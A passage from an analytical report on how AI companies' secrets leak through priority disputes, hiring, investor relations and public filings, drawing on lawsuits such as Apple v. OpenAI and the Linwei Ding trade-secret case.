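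Similarity between two methods is better evidence, but its strength depends on how likely other teams were to arrive at the method independently. Suppose a rival publishes FrontierOrg's recipe. An investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival borrowed the idea, and estimates that the methods would match 90% of the time if it had. The match raises her estimate to only 43% if three in ten independent teams would also have arrived at the recipe, but to 88% if only three in a hundred would have. These numbers are invented, but they show why such disputes need subject experts, who can judge whether other people would have tried the same thing.

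On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of a stronger result, blowup with no outside force. Terence Tao discussed it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. They had used AI heavily. The proof shows that they had a powerful approach by November, but it doesn't show how much of that approach they had before September 8 or who else knew about it. Dated drafts would be better evidence.

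Even if OpenAI did hear about the method, this might not have been a recognition leak. Somebody may have passed on the news to seem well informed, or Buckmaster may have discussed the work freely with colleagues, as mathematicians often do. Whether it was a recognition leak depends on who told whom, and on whether the person who told had promised to keep it private.

A mathematician can defend his claim to priority by publishing his drafts. A secure AI project that believed a rival had taken its method would find its claim much harder to defend, because it would have to show outsiders what it knew and when, and that might reveal more than the leak did.

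## Leaks through hiring and job changes

Hiring can give away a company's secrets before anyone changes jobs, because managers have to make the work sound exciting and candidates have to show what they have done. A collection of LinkedIn profiles from 2015 shows that people in intelligence work listed secret programmes to attract employers. For AI companies, the main evidence is a series of lawsuits over staff who joined OpenAI. These mostly concern files that people allegedly copied, and copying is much easier to prove than a remark in an interview.

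Hiring can leak secrets in four ways:

| Leak | Who gains | What it typically reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's pitch to a candidate | The company, which gets a recruit | Results and plans, and sometimes the method behind them |
| The job advert | The company, which gets suitable applicants | The problems it is working on and the tools it uses |
| The candidate's CV and interview answers | The candidate, and the company interviewing her | What her current employer is doing and how well it works |
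| The knowledge a new hire brings | Her new employer, and the hire herself if it helps her do well | Whole methods, including the ones that failed |

Pitches and adverts give away the hiring company's own secrets. CVs, interviews and new hires give away another company's.

Leaks in job interviews are hard to classify. Suppose an engineer from FrontierOrg, the invented company in RAND's report, interviews at a competitor and tries to show her ability by explaining that her team puts the hardest data last. This is a recognition leak if she hasn't realised that the detail is secret, but if she has, she is knowingly giving a rival her employer's secret to get a job, which is closer to espionage. A new hire who knowingly uses her old employer's secrets is also helping a rival. Both cases are still relevant to the third premise, that hiring carries protected details to rivals.

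### Pitches and adverts

A company can check a job advert for secrets before publishing it. If FrontierOrg advertised for an engineer to rank training documents by difficulty, it would give away half its recipe. An advert for an engineer to work on training data would give away very little, but it would attract many people with the wrong skills. Competitors can learn from the number of adverts as well as the wording. If FrontierOrg advertised one data job last year and eight this month, competitors could guess that something in its data work had succeeded.

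A recruiting pitch is harder to check for secrets because it happens in conversation, often with someone who is good at picking up hints. The candidate also has good reasons to ask about the company's technical plans. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, leading researchers want plenty of computing power, a say in what the company builds and the freedom to tackle problems in their own way. A manager who refuses to discuss any of this may lose the recruit.

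Suppose FrontierOrg describes its recipe to ten candidates and hires two. The other eight now know the recipe and owe the company no loyalty, and some of them will probably join its competitors. If the company had asked candidates to sign a confidentiality agreement first, it could sue anyone who talked, but only after the recipe had leaked and the company had found out.

### Secret programmes on LinkedIn

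In May 2015, a group called Transparency Toolkit released ICWatch, a searchable database of 27,094 résumés of people working in the intelligence community. According to the announcement, which Forno (2015, *ICWatch*) passed on to a mailing list, the résumés included the names and functions of secret surveillance programmes, some previously unknown.

The group relied on public information rather than hacking. According to Vice, people noticed soon after Edward Snowden's disclosures that many intelligence workers were listing the code names of top-secret programmes on their public LinkedIn profiles, where a basic Google search could find them. M.C. McGrath, the group's founder, found some himself and then automated the work. His team's tool searched for known code names, agencies and departments.

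Searching LinkedIn profiles for a known surveillance programme can reveal the names of others. Somebody who lists XKeyscore, a system the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search internet traffic, might list an unfamiliar name beside it. Searching for that name could turn up colleagues whose other skills suggest what the programme does. Sophos' *Database taps LinkedIn, serves up profiles of 27,000 SIGINT workers* reports that Transparency Toolkit used such comparisons to draw inferences about programmes it had not seen mentioned anywhere else.

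A journalist ran a similar search for iTnews' *What LinkedIn says about NSA spy programs* and counted how often each program's name appeared. XKeyscore appeared far more often than any other, and the profiles showed that people had worked on it since some time between 2007 and 2009. The results gave a rough idea of which systems analysts used most and how old XKeyscore was.

McGrath attributed these disclosures to people's need for jobs. In CIO's *New database taps LinkedIn to watch the NSA watchers*, he points out that job seekers have to post their skills, which in intelligence work include intercepting communications and using secret databases, so people listed the NSA's XKeyscore alongside Microsoft Word.

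ICWatch is better evidence of motive than most of the espionage cases. The people in it would almost certainly not have listed the programmes anonymously, because an anonymous CV would not have helped them get a job.

The 27,094 profiles are weaker evidence of how many people leaked. The search terms included the names of agencies and contractors, so many of the profiles may have contained nothing secret. Others named programmes that Snowden's documents had already made famous, and some people may have believed that a programme's name was safe to mention even if the work was classified. The profiles also revealed little about how any programme worked.

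Techdirt's *Transparency Watch Releases Searchable Database Of 27,000 US Intelligence Workers* (2015) stressed that anyone could have collected the same information. Chris Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union had pointed out the code names on LinkedIn nearly two years earlier. The agencies therefore had plenty of time to ask staff to remove them, but either they didn't ask or many people ignored the request.

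The same method should work on AI researchers. For example, three FrontierOrg engineers might update their profiles. One writes that she built a tool to score the difficulty of training documents, another that he designed the order in which a model sees its data, and a third that she helped halve the cost of training. Each line is harmless by itself, but a competitor who reads all three learns most of the training recipe. FrontierOrg could give its staff approved descriptions of their work, but they would have to be impressive enough for people to use.

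### What an interviewer can ask for

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees who had joined OpenAI, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Liu is an engineer. The case concerns consumer devices, so the alleged secrets are mostly about circuit boards, batteries and suppliers. But it contains the most detailed public account of how an AI company allegedly used job interviews to learn a competitor's secrets.

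Apple (2026) alleges in its complaint that OpenAI:

- required candidates to prepare slides for a "Technical Deep Dive" into their work at Apple
- asked them to bring design files, prototypes and "actual parts" to "show and tell" sessions
- had former Apple staff on its interview panels, who used Apple's internal code names to ask about secret projects.

In one interview, Tan allegedly used a code name to ask about the plan for an unannounced product. Another candidate took screenshots and downloaded files about a secret project in the hours before meeting Tan, who then asked about that project. A third was surprised that people had been bringing parts, and said he hadn't known they could take them from the office.

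Apple also cites messages Liu sent to a colleague he was helping to get a job at OpenAI. He told her that somebody else had "fumbled" Tan's questions about an unreleased product. Liu then allegedly helped her study confidential material, and OpenAI hired her. If Apple has understood the messages correctly, these candidates believed that talking well about secrets would improve their chances. This would be more direct evidence that disclosure helps people's careers than the studies of papers that researchers had permission to publish.

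OpenAI replies that Apple is presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). This objection is reasonable for some of the allegations. Almost every interviewer asks about past work. A battery or a sheet of back glass from a phone already on sale isn't secret, because anyone can buy the phone and take it apart. Apple also chose which messages to quote, and often quotes only a few words.

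The alleged question about the unannounced product is harder to defend. A candidate could only reveal Apple's plans or refuse to answer, and someone who wants the job would be reluctant to refuse. The code name means nothing by itself, but using it makes the questioner sound like an insider who already knows the rest. This is one reason the code names in ICWatch could have been useful even to people who never learned how the programmes worked.

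### The market for AI researchers

Researchers now change companies often enough that a secret known to a dozen of them is unlikely to stay at one company for years. Axios reported that Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a month in 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and was reported days later to be rejoining OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence group, and several of them quickly left. In 2025 it also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

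Researchers change jobs partly for money. Some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before these companies go public, and some want to sell their skills now because they worry that AI will soon do much of their work. But Axios reports that status, ambition and ideology can matter as much as pay. A recruiter attributed the moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world".

These few moves were chosen because they made news, and the coverage did not accuse any of the people named of taking anything. They show that the main competitors hire from the same small group of people. Many researchers must therefore have friends, former colleagues and possible future managers at several rival companies, which makes it easy to find out what another company is doing and awkward to treat its staff as adversaries.

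### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of hiring its employees to obtain secrets about its chatbot, Grok, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit twice, the second time without allowing xAI to amend it again.

In her first ruling, in February 2026, Lin wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had accused two of them of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* notes that xAI did not say whether the recruiter had told them to steal it. xAI also did not allege any facts showing that the employees had used stolen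 secrets at OpenAI.

xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused it, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. In June she dismissed the amended complaint, which Konduparty (2026) says centred on one former senior engineer. Asking a new hire to talk about past work, she ruled, does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). xAI also brought a separate case against a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

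These rulings leave open whether anyone took xAI's secrets. At this stage, a judge asks whether the alleged facts would amount to a valid claim if they were true, so Lin did not have to decide what the employees had done. The case shows how hard it is for a company to trace a leak to a rival. The best evidence of what OpenAI did with any secrets would be inside OpenAI, and xAI had to make a plausible claim before a court would order OpenAI to hand it over.

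### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple has more evidence, because people left messages on Apple's laptops. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders asked for protected material, the kind of conduct Lin found missing from xAI's complaint. In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

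OpenAI has denied the allegations from the start, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, but called Apple's request to inspect every relevant device a "huge ask". He did not have to rule, because two days later he approved an agreement in which OpenAI and the other defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert examine copies of the devices and accounts that held it. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that the agreement does not decide whether anyone took a trade secret.

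On November 27, OpenAI countersued. It says an employee who left Apple for OpenAI returned to Apple after six months and took OpenAI's secrets along. In an earlier filing, it said this person had sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accuses Apple of using its employment practices to "trap" people who leave.

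The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). The most useful evidence may come earlier, since the judge has ordered OpenAI to give Apple details of its recruitment practices. Interview instructions and candidates' slides would be much better evidence than the complaint of whether OpenAI was looking for candidates' skills or Apple's secrets.

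### Copied files and remembered knowledge

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple accepts that some of them will inevitably know its secrets. It alleges that they used this knowledge or took files. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, similarly says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but if they brought confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

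Copying files leaves evidence. Apple says Liu kept a work laptop and discovered after he left that a software bug still let him into the company's network storage. He allegedly wrote "LOL" to his former colleague and downloaded dozens of files, including one collection of more than a thousand pages. Matthew Kohel, a lawyer who commented on the case in IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene* (2026), thinks the amount of alleged evidence, including server logs, strengthens Apple's position.

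Nobody could memorise a thousand pages of test procedures, so a hardware company can protect many of its secrets by controlling its files. An AI company is in a worse position if its best insight fits in a few sentences. A FrontierOrg engineer could hand in her laptop, pass every check and describe that insight to her new team on her first morning, and no server would record it. Lawsuits therefore give a distorted picture of how secrets move between AI companies, because copied files are far more likely to end up in court than remembered ideas.

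A remembered insight may also be worth more than a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can adapt a good training method to its own systems and reuse it across generations of models. This is easier if the company hires somebody who has used the method before, because she brings practical skill as well as the idea and will be there to help when something goes wrong.

Knowledge of what didn't work is the hardest to withhold. Apple lists this "negative know-how" among its trade secrets. Suppose the engineer's new colleagues plan to spend a month on an approach that failed at FrontierOrg. If she tells them not to bother, she reveals the result of a secret experiment. If she keeps quiet, they waste the month and she looks incompetent when the approach fails. She could say only that she would try something else first, but a good colleague would guess why.

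It would be unreasonable to bar her from using anything she learned at FrontierOrg, because she learned much of how to do her job there. A fair test is whether a capable engineer who had never worked there would know the same thing. She can use her sense of when a training run is going wrong, but she should not repeat the recipe. Many things fall between the two, such as a rough feeling for which settings to try, and she may not remember where she learned them.

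### Exit checks and clean hiring

Companies try to stop copying by checking staff as they leave. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends that AI companies recover devices, check security logs and have departing staff swear that they have taken nothing. These checks work best when people cooperate, and Liu allegedly ignored Apple's requests for an exit interview. Apple also says Tan and his colleagues gave new recruits an internal document describing Apple's exit checks, and advised them not to say where they were going, so that Apple would not escort them out at once.

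A check on the last day can also come too late. In a separate lawsuit described by Fortune (2025), Apple accused an engineer of copying a "massive volume" of documents before he left for Snap, which makes augmented-reality glasses. He received Snap's offer on October 18 but did not resign until October 30, and allegedly still hid where he was going. Apple said it would have cut off his access if it had known.

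Counihan and colleagues therefore suggest closer monitoring of valuable employees who are interviewing elsewhere, selling shares or hinting that they might resign. In the present market, that could include much of the staff. If 300 of FrontierOrg's employees interview elsewhere in a year and three of them copy files, 99% of the people under suspicion are innocent. Monitoring their downloads might still be sensible, since it does them little harm, but taking away access they need for their work would give them another reason to leave.

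The hiring company can prevent some leaks more easily by not asking for secrets. FrontierOrg could begin each interview by telling the candidate not to reveal anything confidential, then give her a new problem to solve instead of asking about her current project. It could keep her employer's former staff off the interview panel. New staff could confirm in writing that they have brought no files, as Counihan and colleagues advise, and spend their first few months on something other than the problem they worked on before. Under this last rule, the company would go months without using the expertise it may have hired them for.

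Counihan and colleagues are lawyers giving practical advice, and they don't quantify how much any of these measures reduces leaks. Companies also have mixed motives for adopting these measures. Lin's rulings give a company a good reason not to ask for secrets, but less reason to find out whether it has received any. A manager who hears an unusually good idea from a new engineer may prefer not to know where it came from.

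### Keeping people away from rivals

Exit checks cannot stop employees from leaving with secrets they remember, so some employers try to keep them from joining a competitor for a time. They do this in three main ways.

A non-compete clause is a promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving a job. California, where many leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce most of these clauses. Staff at these companies can therefore usually resign and start at a rival the next day, although they must still keep their old employer's secrets.

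During a paid notice period, the company keeps paying the employee while she does no work and sees no new secrets, which gives the secrets she already knows time to lose value. If FrontierOrg's recipe halves the computing needed to train a model, and the rest of the field halves it every eight months anyway, a competitor that received the recipe immediately would need 50% less computing. The saving would fall to about 35% after three months, about 16% after six months, and nothing after eight months. This assumes that the field's progress replaces the recipe. If competitors could combine the recipe with everything else they had learned, it might still halve the computing they need.

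Six months' pay for an engineer who earns $1 million a year is $500,000. If a leak would cost FrontierOrg $20 million, the payment is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that leak by more than 2.5 percentage points. But she can still talk to friends while she waits. In California, she may also prefer to resign and start her new job immediately, and a contract that stopped her would work much like a non-compete.

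The doctrine of inevitable disclosure lets a judge block an employee's move to a new job even if she never agreed to a non-compete and has taken nothing. Her former employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that she could not do it without using the former employer's secrets. American states differ on whether to accept this argument.

The doctrine describes a real problem. An engineer who knows FrontierOrg's recipe cannot forget what worked when she chooses the order of a competitor's training data. But the doctrine punishes her for something she hasn't done, and it would fall hardest on the people with the most expertise. It also conflicts with the freedom to join a competitor, which Lemley describes workers having in California. A narrower court order could let her take the job but keep her off data ordering for six months, although her old employer would struggle to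 check that she complied.

### Protection and innovation

The usual argument for such restrictions is that companies will not pay for research if their staff can take the results to a rival. Suppose FrontierOrg had to spend $60 million on experiments to find its recipe, which would be worth $100 million if it stayed secret and $20 million if an engineer took it elsewhere. With a chance p of losing it, the expected value in millions is

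100 − 80p

The experiments are worth their cost only if p is below 50%. FrontierOrg would not run them at 70%, so a rule that lowered p to 40% would lead it to develop a recipe that otherwise wouldn't exist.

The argument against restrictions is that other companies can also use what people bring with them. If three competitors each saved $40 million with the leaked recipe, they would gain $120 million between them, more than the $80 million that FrontierOrg lost. Restrictions would also stop FrontierOrg from hiring people who know things it doesn't, and keep researchers in jobs where they are less useful. But even when nobody reveals a secret, frequent moves interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, as Axios points out.

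The balance therefore depends on how much research companies would abandon if they had less protection. California's experience suggests that they may not abandon much. Lemley credits the state's laws on changing jobs with helping Silicon Valley to grow. Apple says it has invested hundreds of billions of dollars in its products and the business behind them, and its engineers were free to leave for a competitor during that time. This evidence is not conclusive, because Apple might have invested even more with stronger protection, and Silicon Valley also had good universities and plenty of investors.

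A better test would compare companies in states that changed their rules with similar companies in states that did not. Patents would be a misleading measure of innovation, because a company that can protect its secrets more easily has less reason to patent them. Its patents might fall even if its researchers were inventing as much as before.

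## Leaks through fundraising and investor relations

A company raising money has to convince investors who cannot see what it knows, and its most convincing evidence is often the information it wants to keep secret, so even a careful company has a reason to reveal something. It is harder to establish whether secrets reach rivals this way. In the best-documented AI case, the engineer Linwei Ding copied Google's files while promoting his own start-up in China, but the evidence does not show that any investor received them.

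### Why investors ask about the method

Arrow's paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is a basic problem with selling information. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and once he has seen it he has less reason to pay.

Suppose the chief executive of FrontierOrg, the invented company in RAND's report, tells an investor that her company has halved its training costs, and he asks how. She could explain that the company trains on the hardest data last, but he would then know the core of the method and could leave without investing. If she refuses to explain, he has only her word that the costs fell.

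AI companies can partly avoid the paradox, because investors can test a model without learning how the company built it. An afternoon of hard questions is enough for them to judge whether the model is good, but not to learn what it cost to train or how soon a competitor could match it. The company's value depends heavily on both, so they will keep asking about the method.

Investors who decline to buy shares are a greater risk than those who buy them, because shareholders own part of the company and so have a reason to protect its recipe. A confidentiality agreement would bind those who decline, but venture capital firms often refuse to sign one before a first meeting because they hear many similar pitches.

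### When revealing part of a secret pays

In 1983 Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modelled a company that reveals part of its knowledge to raise money on better terms, and so helps its rivals. A much simpler example, with made-up numbers, shows why a company might accept that tradeoff.

FrontierOrg wants to raise $100 million by selling new shares. After the investment, the company will be worth $1,000 million if it has the recipe and $400 million if it doesn't. Investors think the two are equally likely, so they value the company at $700 million and ask for a seventh of it. The existing owners, who know the recipe is real, keep six-sevenths of $1,000 million, or about $857 million.

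Now suppose the chief executive reveals a detail that only a company with the recipe could know. Investors believe her, but rivals learn the detail too, which costs FrontierOrg L million dollars. The new investors still need shares worth $100 million, so the existing owners keep, in millions,

900 − L

This is better than $857 million if L is below about 43. Revealing a detail that costs the company $20 million leaves the owners $23 million better off. Revealing the whole recipe would cost the company $200 million and leave the owners much worse off, so they reveal only part of it.

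The pressure grows if other companies with good methods are already revealing details. Investors may then conclude that a silent company has nothing to reveal, value it at $400 million and ask for a quarter of the shares. It also grows with the amount of money the company needs:

| Money raised | What investors infer from silence | Largest loss the owners would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Even chance that the recipe exists | $43 million |
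| $100 million | No recipe | $150 million |
| $300 million | Even chance that the recipe exists | $129 million |
| $300 million | No recipe | $450 million |

A company with a single rich backer who already understands the work, as DeepSeek had at first, largely escapes this pressure.

The example assumes that nobody can fake the detail. But a start-up with no method of its own could hire someone who knows a competitor's method, or copy the competitor's files, and present the secret as proof of its own ability. The start-up would then get the money through a leak that harms the competitor.

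A detail that a project's owners choose to reveal is authorised publicity. A chief executive who is cleared only to describe the savings from a method leaks if she explains the method itself when an investor looks doubtful.

### From the pitch deck to the stock exchange

A pitch deck, the slides a company shows investors, is designed to be easy to pass on. If FrontierOrg emails its deck to 40 investors, some will forward it to colleagues and advisers, and the company won't know who has it. A slide on how the company will spend the money it raises may be more useful to competitors than its claims about its current model, because they can learn the size and date of the next model from it.

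Investors who are still interested carry out due diligence, the checks they make before investing. They may ask for training records, cost figures or a long talk with the engineers. An accountant could confirm what FrontierOrg spent on computing, but only someone who trains models could judge whether the recipe works on larger ones. That person could also use the recipe, and may already advise a competitor.

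Investors can also carry knowledge between the companies they back. For example, a partner at a fund might hear that FrontierOrg has gained a lot from reordering its data, then advise another company the next day to look harder at data ordering. He has told the second company where to look, even though he hasn't shared the method and may sincerely think he is only giving good advice.

Suppliers can also leak a project's secrets while promoting their own products. FrontierOrg has to tell its chip supplier roughly how large its next model will be so that the supplier can plan deliveries. At a product launch, the supplier's chief executive puts the model's size on a slide to show potential customers how powerful the new chips are, revealing the secret even though FrontierOrg's own staff kept quiet. FrontierOrg could forbid such disclosures in the contract, but it would first have to recognise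 that the model's size needs protection, which is easy to miss when it treats the number as a routine detail in orders and delivery schedules.

Once a company goes public, its executives normally take questions from financial analysts on quarterly calls. As with questions after a conference talk, a refusal to answer can be a clue.

### Anthropic's prospectus

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The document includes a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in it. Parekh also notes that SpaceX, which has an AI division, had already listed in June, and that people expect OpenAI to follow in 2027.

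Anthropic's S-1 filing gave competitors a much clearer view of its plans for computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, probably because it counts different obligations from those in the $567 billion figure. The filing also contains quarterly revenue and computing costs from the beginning of 2025 to the middle of 2026, which Parekh charts.

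Mowshowitz read the filing closely and listed ten main findings, none of which is a training method. They cover the company's finances, who controls it, its attitude to risk and its plan to have AI help build better AI, which he considers the core of the business. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Competitors can learn from this where Anthropic plans to focus, but any large AI company was probably already pursuing the same goal.

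These disclosures were deliberate, and US law required many of them, so they were not leaks. But they are more useful to competitors than a boast in a pitch deck, because a company that lies in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties. If FrontierOrg's prospectus showed that its computing costs had barely grown in a year when its models improved enormously, rivals could be fairly sure that it had found a cheaper way to train them. The value of such a hint depends on how hard the method is to find.

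### What Linwei Ding told investors

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential documents in May 2022. He pasted them into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. At trial it presented 105 of them as trade secrets. These described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

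Less than a month after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. Ding took part in Rongshu's fundraising meetings from December 2022. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. A MiraclePlus affiliate later received 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

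Ding promoted himself and his company in several ways:

- He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.
- He told them he was one of ten people in the world who could do this, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.
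- He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document about Google's computing platform, which added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".
- He gave investors a presentation that cited Chinese government policies in favour of AI.
- He applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to "the international level". Such programmes offer salaries, research funds and other rewards to people who bring their knowledge to China.

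Ding did not tell Google about either company. In December 2023 he uploaded more files while in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work at Google, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A former intern had been scanning Ding's badge at the office so that he would appear to be there.

He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing on November 24. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Google's monitoring had recorded more than a thousand suspicious transfers, but no one acted on them, and it was his attempt to raise money that exposed him. Founders almost always have to tell potential investors who they are, so a company might catch others by checking start-up events for its employees'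 names.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

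### Whether the secrets reached anyone

In closing arguments, a prosecutor told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If she was right, ordinary questions from investors encouraged Ding's theft from his employer.

But Ding's upload to his own account did not by itself disclose the documents, and his lawyer said that he never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. The main period of copying ended about seven months before the Beijing conference, so the questions must have come from earlier meetings. Investors certainly heard Ding's claims about what he could build, but those claims could have won him money without any of Google's technical details leaving his account.

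The value of the files is disputed too. Government experts testified that the files would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google ten years. The defence replied that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents, that some had no confidentiality label and that patents had already made some of the information public. The jury accepted that the documents contained trade secrets, but this doesn't show that a small start-up could have built a supercomputer from them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

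Ding's case therefore only weakly supports the third premise, that fundraising leaks protected details to rivals. It is better evidence that the hope of funding can lead an insider to collect secrets.

### Ambition, money or service to a state

Service to the Chinese state is the weakest explanation. Prosecutors relied on the talent application, the slides about national policy and an internal plan to sell services to state bodies and universities, all of which date from the last months of 2023, after the main copying had ended. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues worked for the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it secrets. The evidence suggested only that he had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). An acquittal does not prove that he had no wish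 to help China, but start-up founders in any country will quote government policy when it might help them win a contract.

Money explains much more of what Ding did. Chhabria wrote in a June order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), that there was "overwhelming evidence" Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. The salary Rongshu offered him, about $14,800 a month, was not especially high for an experienced Silicon Valley engineer. The larger rewards would have come from shares and from running a company.

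Ambition could explain why Ding both sought money and boasted. The prosecutor argued that he wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him. At Google he was an engineer, but in China he could be a chief executive and present himself as someone only nine other people could equal. He told Google's investigator that he had wanted proof of his work, an excuse that was probably a convenient lie but also appealed to a need for credit.

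The rough test for recognition, whether he would have done it anonymously, doesn't help here. Investors don't fund anonymous founders, so he needed his name on the pitch whether he wanted wealth or admiration. Most likely, he wanted to become a successful founder, which would have brought him both, and saw the state as a customer. Even if he showed investors a stolen detail, the case would not fit the definition of a recognition leak well, because he was building a potential rival to his employer and knew what he was doing.

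### Controls before a company is listed

The simplest control is to reveal details in stages, and only to investors who are close to paying. FrontierOrg could show 40 investors its test scores and let the eight most serious ones try the model. It could then pay an independent engineer to inspect the training records of two or three runs and tell the last two investors whether the claimed saving is real. The engineer would be the only outsider who needed to see the recipe. In the earlier example, the owners would get most of the benefit of disclosure and lose much less, provided investors trusted the engineer and she kept the secret.

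A small start-up may not be able to insist on these conditions, since an investor who dislikes them can choose another company. A famous company like Anthropic can insist on them. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of that, so it hardly needs to tell an investor a secret to close a deal.

Limits on investors who also back rivals are harder to agree on. FrontierOrg could refuse their money, but the investors who understand AI best have probably already invested in other AI companies. It could accept the money and withhold technical reports, or ask an investor's representative to leave board meetings when the board discusses methods. Some funds might offer to have different partners handle competing companies. This can keep the companies' documents separate, but the partners still work for the same fund and share an interest in its profits.

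Governments can also pressure investors. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's funds and a related company, as VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. An investor who fears such sanctions has a reason to ask founders where their technology came from. But sanctions will worry funds that want American money far more than funds that can raise all they need in China, and a founder who answers the question may reveal the secrets it is meant to protect.

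### Disclosure rules and redaction

Once a company is listed, the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure restricts what its executives can tell selected investors and analysts. If they share important unpublished information with these people, the company must publish it too, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was accidental. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

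This gives executives a good reason to say less in private meetings. But the SEC wrote the rule to treat investors fairly, and it can make an accidental leak worse. Suppose FrontierOrg's finance chief tells one analyst that a new training method will double the company's profits, and explains the method. The company must then publish the news about its profits. It may be able to leave out the method if investors can understand the news without it, but competitors will still learn that the method exists. The rule also doesn't cover technical details too minor to affect the share price, and it doesn't apply to most private companies.

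Companies that file with the SEC must attach their most important contracts, but they may redact terms that they treat as confidential and that investors don't need for their decisions. An AI developer could use this to hide the price it pays per chip or the chip delivery dates.

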